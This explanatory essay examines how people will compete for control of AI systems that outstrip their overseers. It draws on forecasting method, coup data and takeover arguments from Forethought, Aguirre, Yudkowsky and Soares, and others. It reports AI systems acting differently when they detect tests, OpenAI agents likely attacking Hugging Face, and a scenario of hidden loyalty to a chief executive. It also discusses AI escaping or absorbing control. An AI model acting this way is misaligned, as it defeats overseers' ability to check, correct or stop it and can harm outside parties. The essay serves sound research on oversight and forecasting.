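# Forecasting how people will compete for control of AI systems more capable than their overseers

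## What is being forecast, and about whom

An AI system can become better at its work than the people in charge of it, who can then no longer foresee in detail what it will do. A separate task is to forecast how company heads, officials, officers and governments will behave when they want to gain or keep control of such a system. The methods for this come from political science, economics, the study of war and the practice of scoring predictions against outcomes.

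We may be able to forecast how people will compete for control of an AI system without being able to predict what the system itself will do. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example from chess. A person playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can easily predict that it will win, but would need equal skill to predict its moves. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Now suppose that whoever owns the computer collects the prize money. The moves are still unpredictable, but the behavior of the people involved is fairly familiar. Somebody will try to buy the computer, somebody may try to steal it, and the organisers will argue about banning it. People have competed for armies, mints and oil fields in much the same way, and forecasters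 can draw on the records of those contests.

We don't know how far our familiarity with human power struggles carries over to contests for control of AI, partly because the contestants will take advice from the systems they are fighting over. A head of state could plan with an AI that is a better strategist than any human. Because such a system is hard to predict, the leader's actions would become harder to predict too.

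### The terms

An *overseer* is a person or body with the formal authority to direct, restrict or shut down an AI system, such as the chief executive of the company that trains it or a regulator who can order it off the market. The *capability gap* is the difference in skill between the system and its overseers at the tasks that matter for directing it. An engineer who approves ten thousand lines of machine-written code that she cannot follow faces such a gap. The chess program Stockfish outplays its owner, but this does not create a gap, because the owner can still close the program.

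Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money or control of broadly useful technology. *Human power-seeking* is narrower, and means action by a person, company or state to gain or keep control over others, here by controlling an AI system. A president who insists that army robots obey him ahead of the law is seeking power in this sense. A company that buys more chips to serve more customers gains power as Bales defines it, but such purchases are so common that a forecaster who counted them all as power-seeking would learn little. The hard cases mostly involve *frontier developers*, the companies that build some of the most capable AI systems in existence, because they can use the same data centre to serve customers and to gain control over others.

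A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The ability to find and destroy all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and to shoot down any missiles the rival still fired, would probably qualify, but a six-month lead on coding tests does not.

*Loss of control* means that no human can direct, correct or stop an AI system, for instance because copies of it run on computers that nobody can locate. It differs from tyranny, in which someone does control the AI, such as a general whose robot army obeys him perfectly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore list human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

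In forecasting, a *reference class is* the set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to learn a frequency from, and a *base rate* is how often an event has occurred in that class. If boards had tried to dismiss founders forty times and the founder had kept control in ten of those cases, the base rate of founders keeping control would be 25 per cent. People disagree about which class to use. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, acknowledges that coups have been rare in stable democracies. A forecaster who takes stable democracies as the class therefore starts with a low number. But Forethought also argues that AI could free a plotter from the need for human supporters. If that need has helped keep coups rare, the old frequency may no longer apply.

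### Three contests

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power, using AI in place of human supporters. Forethought expects such a coup to come most likely from heads of state, military officials or leaders of frontier AI projects. These people compete in three contests, each with its own stakes and methods.

Inside a company, founders and chief executives compete with boards and staff over who directs the system. Executives stand to gain privileged access. Forethought describes how they could demand exclusive use of the newest capabilities on grounds of security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person might have millions of highly capable systems at their disposal. A board has the formal power to dismiss the executive, but only if it learns what is going on and if staff and investors accept the decision. Staff can refuse work, resign or tell outsiders,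 but they have leverage only as long as the company needs them. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, a developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but management rejects them, saying they would reduce productivity. Even if nobody is planning a coup at that point, the system will now carry out unethical but legal orders, which could include hiding a loyalty to the chief executive in the next generation of systems.

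Companies and their governments compete over who may use a system and for what. A government stands to gain military strength, administrative reach and a greater ability to monitor its population. It can legislate, attach conditions to its purchases, restrict what companies release, or bring development into one central project. A company wants revenue, the freedom to sell, and sometimes a say over uses it objects to. It has no police and must obey the government's laws, but it knows the technology better than officials do and can write limits into its contracts. In Persuasion, the magazine's Yascha Mounk and the policy writer Dean Ball discuss restrictions on the use of AI for autonomous weapons and domestic political surveillance, which Mounk calls one of the major sticking points. Companies can also try to influence what officials fear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI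 Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they liken it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat.

States may compete for control because it could bring dominance and because they fear that a rival will get there first. They can fund national programmes, restrict chip exports, spy, sabotage a rival's computers, threaten its data centres or negotiate limits, though their practical options are narrower. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless research, though they think a visible and very rapid jump in capability could change that. Public statements are a poor guide to what states will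 do. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, but the United States has since loosened its controls on advanced chips for China more than once. China does not appear in public to be racing for superintelligence at all.

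The outcome of one contest can affect the others. Forethought points out that a coup in the country leading in AI could give its leaders effective control over the rest of the world, if that country were far enough ahead. A forecast about one boardroom may therefore bear on the balance between states, and a forecaster who treats the three contests as independent will get the joint probabilities wrong.

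### Where systems already exceed their overseers

As of October 2026, the gap in capability between AI systems and their overseers is wide in some tasks, including persuasion, and absent in others. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This matters for oversight because an overseer may have to judge a recommendation that the system itself wrote. Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation for its model GPT-6 Astra, report that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result. An overseer who relies on tests may therefore see behavior that will not recur in use.

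Overseers can also be slow to notice what their AI systems have done. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July 2026 that its own agents had likely attacked the AI platform Hugging Face a week earlier. It still had the authority to intervene, and it then moved to contain them.

No system has shown that it can run AI research without people. Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. But a 2026 statement signed by co-founders and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others, says only that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". It also warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the systems. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces the statement on his website. Superintelligence remains theoretical. A few writers hold that AGI has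 already arrived, but most do not. Forethought judged in 2025 that robots still needed significant technical progress before they could match humans at every physical task.

All of this depends on measuring AI capability, but Rendall and colleagues call current assessments imprecise and often inaccurate, and add that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles. Two rivals can look at the same system and disagree about how far ahead its owner is. This matters for forecasting what people will do, because they act on their estimate of the gap.

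### Three positions

People who write about this subject disagree about whether a highly capable system would do what its holder wants, and about whether its capability would give the holder power over rivals.

Forethought argues that human ambition around AI is predictable enough to plan for, without needing to predict what the AI system will come up with. It reasons that even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to work. Advanced AI could do that work and obey one person. Leaders will press for obedient systems because they would benefit from them immediately, whatever they intend later, and military rivalry will give them a reason to hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason similarly when they recommend acting now to spread data centres and chip supply across democratic countries and to keep frontier AI available to many parties.

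The argument better supports a forecast that people will press for obedient systems than a forecast that they will seize a state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general objection that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought partly concedes this when it suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if a clear opportunity arose.

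Yudkowsky and Soares think the human contest will hardly matter, because the AI system would end up with the power. On their website, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* argues that present techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. Fixing that would normally take a great deal of trial and error, but a first failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. It concludes that the winner's identity is irrelevant: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Rendall and colleagues are more guarded. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become the "hierarch".

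A review in Lawfare objects that the book's case depends on three questions it leaves unsettled: how hard it is to align AI (get it to pursue the goals people intend), whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Expert opinion is alarming, but it does not settle these questions either. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, just over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that an inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

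Human conduct still matters even on the bleak view. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website that stopping is possible and that the main obstacle is world leaders' failure to realise the danger. That is a claim about what leaders will do, so a forecaster can examine it. If the contest for control decides whether anyone builds the system, it matters a great deal until the system is built.

The third group doubts that AI will give anyone decisive power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a transformative tool, like electricity and the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They disagree with the other two groups because, as dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they do not accept that a more capable model is automatically more powerful, and they look for safety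 in institutions and incentives. Rendall and colleagues summarise a military argument from the political scientist James Fearon that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others add that espionage would soon erode any lead.

Critics dispute the choice of reference class. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" to "AI is normal", and that the later steps do not follow from the first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer a writer who accepts that AI looks like a normal technology in the economic data but wants limits on releases because of cyber and biological risks. They set out the drawbacks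 of such intervention and favour building resilience. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is fair, but it does not help estimate how probable the threat is.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi share the doubt about all-powerful AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call the consequences of AI impossible to predict, because imperfect technologies will collide with imperfect societies. Yet Farrell, introducing the paper in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, urges people to reason from social science and history instead of thought experiments. A forecaster of human conduct would use those sources anyway. The warning about unpredictability is a stronger objection to long,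 detailed scenarios than to narrow questions about the near future.

Much of this conduct will take place before anyone learns which camp is right. Rendall and colleagues observe that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis even if the fear had no basis. Officials who believe in a decisive advantage will compete for it whether or not it exists. A forecaster can therefore leave the dispute about AI partly open and ask what the contestants believe, but the dispute matters again when the forecast is about who holds power at the end.

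### The order of work

A forecaster starts with a question whose answer anyone could later check, such as "Will the board of a named company remove its chief executive before 1 January 2028?" rather than "Will there be a struggle for control of AI?" The forecaster then estimates the base rate before considering any theory, because a good story about founders or superpowers makes it easy to forget how rarely such events happen. Political and economic models give reasons to raise or lower that estimate, and historical cases show whether people in comparable positions behaved as the models predict. Experiments and role-play exercises let researchers vary one condition at a time, which is impossible with historical cases, but the stakes are only pretend. Finally, the forecaster checks the result against what developers and governments have done around AI in recent years and settles on a probability,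 which should be open to revision as new evidence appears.

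## Separating what a capability gap hides from what it leaves predictable

Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could have played at least as well by copying those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known all its moves in advance. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, states the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. This excludes games like tic-tac-toe, where most children learn to force a draw even against a more intelligent opponent. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described how authors in his field felt an "opaque wall across the future" when they tried to write about intelligences greater than their own.

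Under Vingean uncertainty, a person who cannot predict a more capable agent's moves can still be confident of the result, even though the moves determine it. Without that confidence, forecasters could do very little. Suppose a person plays against Stockfish and writes down odds before each of its moves, such as 50 per cent for one move, 30 for another and 20 for a third. Her odds are accurate, in that the moves she puts at 30 per cent turn up about 30 per cent of the time. A second machine rolls dice to pick its moves with exactly her odds. She expects the same of both machines on each move, but she should still bet on Stockfish to beat her and on herself to beat the dice. The move she put at 20 per cent usually has a strength she missed if Stockfish plays it, but is usually as bad as it looked if the dice pick it.

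On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain what a capability gap hides. The rules determine how every line of play ends, but nobody can see all the consequences, and a stronger player sees more of them. An observer knows that the chess engine Stockfish calculates further ahead than she does, but she cannot express that knowledge as odds on single moves.

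### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to prove the principle formally in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

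The proof's weak point is its assumption that anyone who can predict a decision must be as smart as whoever made it. A reader of the Arbital entry on Vinge's principle objects that a person with enough paper could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand, and so predict its moves without being good at chess. This would take an absurdly long time, and the entry claims only that people can't predict the moves without a machine's help. Someone with an identical copy of the engine could simply run it. So the proof shows that a person can't predict all the decisions unaided and in time to use the predictions. That limit still applies to nearly everyone who forecasts a contest over AI. Even a forecaster with a copy of the system would rarely know what its owner had told it.

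The proof is also about predicting all of the decisions. A club player can often predict that a chess engine will recapture when its opponent takes its queen, without being a grandmaster. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance and says that his result only limits how much better. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise, measured by how far an event changes the predictor's beliefs, grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. On the usual formula, a move that lowers an observer's confidence that White is winning from 80 per cent to 30 per cent carries about 0.84 bits of surprise, and a move that does not change her confidence carries none. He gives no data for the rule, and it treats intelligence as a single quantity, although a system can be far better than its overseers at persuasion and worse at plumbing.

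People can still predict the outcome when they know a more capable system's goal. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero, who knew the goal, could predict only that their systems would try to win, and the systems did win. If someone altered the chess engine Stockfish so that it tried to lose, an observer who had not heard about the change would still confidently expect it to win, and the better the engine was, the more reliably she would be wrong. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people do not know a system's overall goal precisely, or know it only in terms as vague as making the world better.

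He also collects suggestions for what people could still predict. Michael Nielsen proposes starting with what the laws of physics exclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that if several systems compete, economic rationality will make some of their behaviour predictable. Bostrom adds that the values of the people who create superintelligence may determine what the world looks like afterwards. If so, forecasting that world would largely mean forecasting those people's values. But this assumes that the creators' values end up in the machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

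### What nobody can predict

Some things are unpredictable, however capable the predictor. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* uses the weather as its main example. Atmospheric simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the location's historical climate.

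Better instruments extend forecasts of a chaotic system only a little. For example, if the error in a forecast doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only another ten. Nobody can measure with perfect precision, and Heninger and Johnson argue that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make large movements unpredictable surprisingly soon. One can often still predict the statistics, as a climate table does, although in some chaotic systems these also shift unpredictably.

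AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same investigation, contrasts chess with pinball. A machine can plan much better than a person at chess, but neither can plan the next pinball shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before returning. Chaos therefore limits what an AI system can plan as well as what a forecaster can predict. AI Impacts describes stories in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice with the next person she meets, and a long chain of events then leads to the end of humanity. No intelligence could plan that, because something chaotic would break the chain. A forecaster can safely give such stories very little weight.

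The limit constrains a system less if the system can keep intervening. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post points out that people cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where it bounces wildly. AI Impacts agrees that chaotic systems can be partly controllable if someone adjusts the inputs every day.

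The same reasoning applies to the human brain, but with less certainty. According to AI Impacts, chaos among neurons typically makes precise prediction impossible after less than a second. Where the brain behaves chaotically, a system therefore could not test a conversation on an exact simulation of someone's brain and pick the words that worked. It is not known whether the whole brain behaves chaotically. Another commenter replies that people are easy to manipulate anyway, and confidence tricksters do so without simulating neurons.

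It is also unclear how much intelligence helps people lead a government or company. According to AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that it matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people fall back on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

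### Why people are easier to predict

AI Impacts suggests that the best way to predict another person is to put one's own mind into a similar state, which works because human brains are built alike. A forecaster can roughly imagine being a chief executive whom the board is about to dismiss, but has no comparable way to imagine being a new AI system. Predicting outcomes also requires knowing people's goals, and the forecaster usually has a fair idea of what people in these contests want, such as to keep their jobs, win the next election or avoid being at a rival's mercy.

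A forecaster is used to predicting people who think for themselves or with help from other people. Someone advised by a much more capable AI system may surprise her, because the system can offer options she could not have listed, it can change the person's mind, and the person may be wrong about who is in control.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates why options are hard to forecast with the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. Suppose a forecaster thinks the threatened chief executive might resign, bargain, rally the staff or sue. If she gives these four options probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, she leaves nothing for a fifth that his AI system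 might find and that she might not recognise even if she saw it. A question about the result, such as whether he will still hold the post in a year, does not require her list to be complete. But her base rate still depends partly on its completeness, because the executives in her past cases chose from much the same options as those she listed.

Arbital notes that a system less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching among possibilities that humans find hard to explore. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved in a way that the company's overseers had not foreseen.

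### Advice that changes minds

A leader may start with predictable aims and then discuss them with an AI system. The best evidence on what such conversations can do comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the June preprint described earlier. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, in which either an AI system or a human tried to persuade the participant. The human persuaders were laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and practise for hours, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses.

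In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. The debaters shifted them much less. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. In the same experiment, they also made some of the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as a person.

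| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI restricted to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did about as well as the coached debaters, so most of the unrestricted AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the thirteen groups of persuaders, the number of such claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much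 of what the partner said was false.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI's increase was just over three times the canvassers', up from nearly three times in the first version of the preprint.

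When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Unlike the paid survey volunteers, a defence minister has other advisers, and she may know more about her subject than they did about theirs. But the volunteers mostly had short conversations with a stranger, while a minister might consult the same system every morning for years, which the experiments did not test. If influence fades within months and has to be renewed, daily advice would maintain it much better than a single brilliant message.

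Who chose and instructed the adviser matters a good deal to a forecaster. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to the companies that supply persuasive systems, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. But the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, where Hackenburg and others found that developers could train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. An executive's opponents on the board could therefore have a persuasive adviser too.

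### Mistakes about who is in control

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her growing company. If she sleeps for eight hours by her own clock, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, her staff mean well but can't wait for her, so they find ways to route decisions around her. She would still sign documents and give interviews, but a forecaster who relied on those interviews would be wrong about what the company did next.

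Someone who wrongly believes she controls an AI system might promise a regulator that she can withdraw the product at any time, or turn down a compromise because she thinks she can always shut the system down. A government might make the opposite mistake and panic because it wrongly believes a rival has lost control of its system.

Aguirre says meaningful human control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A forecaster can ask when an overseer last did any of these things and whether it worked. If an overseer has approved every recommendation for a year, outsiders can't tell whether she is in control, and she may not know either until she refuses a recommendation.

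### Two players and two engines

Suppose two amateur chess players, Ruth and Omar, play a match for £10,000 under rules that allow computer help. Each has an equally strong engine. A spectator cannot predict their moves or who will win, but she can predict with some confidence that both will consult their engines and that neither will give theirs up.

If both use their engines, each has about an even chance of winning, worth £5,000. If Ruth alone gives hers up, she will almost certainly lose. If Omar gives his up, Ruth can expect nearly £10,000 by keeping hers, or £5,000 by playing fair too. So Ruth does better with the engine whatever Omar does, and the same goes for Omar. They may both prefer ordinary chess, but without an arbiter who can check for hidden engines, that preference probably won't change what they do.

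The spectator can work this out from the prize and the rules, without understanding the position on the board. She could be wrong if Ruth cares more about her pride than the money, or if the engine crashes so often that Ruth stops trusting it.

Suppose the engines now affect the players in the ways described above. Omar's engine shows him a sacrifice that neither he nor the spectator would have considered. If it can talk, it may also persuade him not to offer a draw he had planned. By the thirtieth move, both players are mostly playing the moves their engines choose. If somebody has set Ruth's engine to prolong games instead of winning them, she may lose the match without learning why. The spectator was still right that Ruth would keep using her engine, but would have been wrong to expect it to serve Ruth's interests.

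### Whether the system would absorb power

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that the winner of a competition for superintelligence would not get something worth having, though most forecasts of human competition over AI assume otherwise. He thinks that as AI becomes more intelligent, more general and especially more autonomous, it will grant less power to its owners and absorb more of it. The first builder "would not control or possess it for long if at all". If he is right, a ruler could not rely on such a system for protection. His earlier *Keep the Future Human* (2023) helps to show which systems he means. It describes current AI as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope, whereas full AGI would be capable, general and autonomous at once.

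He gives three arguments. The first is that control is adversarial, and people would lose a contest against something faster and more strategic. The second is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be so much faster and more complex than its overseers that control would become impossible or meaningless. The third is that companies and states are racing, and economic pressure pushes them to delegate more and more.

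Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion because they doubt that training gives a system the goals its makers want. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they hold that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, and Lawfare quotes them comparing a war against it to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a hostile review, reports that they call the competition a "suicide race" and reject the term "arms race". Solving alignment would considerably weaken their case, but Aguirre's slow chief executive would still be in trouble, because her staff are already loyal to her.

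Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that chess is a poor model for the real world. Its author suspects that large social systems are too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever they are. Chaos limits prediction, which supports this suspicion and gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could steer an election exactly as it liked. But a system could escape one company's control without steering a whole society.

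Capability alone may also be insufficient for a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* counts an AI as rationally trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to a takeover, and sees a realistic chance of success. A very capable system might never meet those conditions, which is a fair objection to treating takeover as automatic. The objection doesn't address the case of the slow chief executive, though, because her staff were not plotting against her.

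*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to make human authority real by giving AI duties like those of a professional adviser. The AI would have to be loyal, be open about what it does and obtain informed consent for important decisions. It would also help its operators foresee the long-term effects of those decisions. Clients keep some authority over lawyers who know far more law than they do, partly because they can get a second opinion and courts can punish dishonest lawyers. It is much less clear who could check the advice of a system that no human can understand.

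Aguirre concedes that developers might in theory be able to control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified parts, which are mathematically proven to do what their designers specified, and extended its abilities slowly and with extreme care. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. Clark finds the case for lost control increasingly hard to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others had warned about for years now show up in deployed systems. That is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but a system can misbehave without escaping control. The argument from speed and delegation looks like the strongest of Aguirre's three, and it is partly a forecast about people, because it depends largely on whether they choose to hand over decisions faster than they can check them.

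### When people stop deciding

A forecast about people holds only while people still make the decisions. If Aguirre is right, a forecast that two states will fund rival programmes next year would still hold, since governments compete for the power they expect to gain. But a forecast that the winning state will dominate the other ten years later might fail, because by then neither government may control anything important. Forecasters can state the condition ("provided that the cabinet can still overrule the system") and separately estimate how likely it is to hold when they set the final probability.

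People will not hand over every decision at once. A company could let an AI system run its purchasing and much of its hiring while the law still required human directors to vote on dismissing the chief executive. Predicting that vote would depend on predicting what people do for longer than predicting the company's purchases would, although the directors might ask the system how to vote.

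## Writing questions that can be scored and finding base rates

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) remarked in passing that President Robert Mugabe's exit from power in Zimbabwe was "likely to be the result of a coup". They were right, as the army removed him in November 2017, but nobody could have scored the forecast because it had no deadline and no numerical probability. If Mugabe had still been president in 2019, Powell and Thyne could have said that the coup was still to come.

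"People will fight over this system" is too vague to score. A question that can be scored needs a named actor, an act that outsiders can observe, a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to apply the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which holds that someone who could see the future should be able to give a definite answer. The forecast about a fight fails this test because a clairvoyant who saw a chief executive shouting at two directors would not know whether that counted.

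Here is one question for each of the three contests, with a bad version beside it.

| Contest | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a company | Will OpenAI's board stand up to Sam Altman? | Will anyone other than Sam Altman serve as chief executive of OpenAI for seven consecutive days, all before 1 January 2028 (UTC), according to OpenAI's website or, failing that, both Reuters and the Associated Press? |
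| Company and government | Will the US government take over Anthropic? | Before 1 January 2028 (UTC), will the US government own more than half of Anthropic's voting shares, or appoint someone who can overrule its chief executive, according to a published order, statute, court record or company filing? |
| Between states | Will the United States and China fight over AI? | Before 1 January 2028 (UTC), will the US Commerce Department publish in the Federal Register a rule that requires a licence to export to China a data-centre processor that needed none on 1 November 2026? |

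FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* shows the problem with badly worded questions using a robotaxi example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit and a first paying passenger could all count as expanding, and they might come months apart. "Take over" is just as vague, since it could mean strict conditions in a contract, a minority stake, an official on the board or soldiers in the data centre.

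The first question's seven-day minimum matters because OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he was back within five days. Without the minimum, that episode would have counted as a change of control. Even the better version has what Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls a trivial pathway. Altman could become executive chairman, hand his old title to a deputy and go on directing the company's systems. A second question about the chairmanship would cover this case.

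Narrow wording can also miss the event the forecaster cares about. A question about a numbered bill resolves "no" if Congress passes the same text inside a larger bill, so the second question accepts several kinds of document. The third question would not count a government tightening controls by quietly refusing licences under the existing rules. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a real example. One question was whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

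Someone also has to decide how a question resolves. The same article describes a bet made in 2016 on whether restaurants would "regularly" sell a meal made from cultured meat for under $100. By the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking in advance whether its own administrators or an outside party have sole authority over the resolution. The choice of arbiter needs extra care in a contest for control, because a company or ministry fighting for a system has an interest in the answer.

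### Legality and motive

Whether someone controls a system is easier to score than whether they seized it illegally, even though the illegality is what makes a seizure alarming. Courts are slow, and the winner may influence them. When President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike, it was clear on the first day who was in charge of the mills, but the Supreme Court took about eight weeks to rule that he had no power to seize them. In Zimbabwe, the army insisted that it was not staging a coup, and within days of Mugabe's resignation the High Court ruled that its intervention had been lawful. That ruling could have led a question about an "illegal seizure of power" to resolve "no".

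Powell and Thyne keep illegality in their definition of a coup attempt, which required some difficult judgements. In 1962 Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria through a vote of the assembly, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. They do not count this as a coup attempt, because he took office within the rules and a leader who later takes more power is not attacking the sitting leader. They also exclude the case of a Thai general who "bluntly" advised the prime minister to resign in 2008, because the advice was legal.

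Motive is even harder to establish. Some researchers call a coup successful only if it installs a government of the plotters' choosing. Powell and Thyne reject this test because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted, and nearly all plotters claim to want freedom and democracy. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, its leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing, which could mean that they failed or that this was their plan. Powell and Thyne instead count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By this rule, the 1991 Soviet coup failed because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

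Such a rule lets people settle a question quickly. After an attempted coup in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne added it to their data provisionally and promised to code the outcome within a week. A question about a contest over AI should also be quick to settle if it is about who holds a post, who owns the shares or whether someone can overrule the chief executive. A forecaster who cares about legality can estimate separately how often such a change would break the law.

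Observable changes of control are still an imperfect guide to who controls an AI system. If a system were secretly loyal to one executive, as in the Forethought scenario described earlier, posts and shareholdings might not change until the executive used that loyalty. Powell and Thyne face a similar problem with secret plots and exclude them, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. A company might likewise falsely announce that it had foiled an attempt to steal its model.

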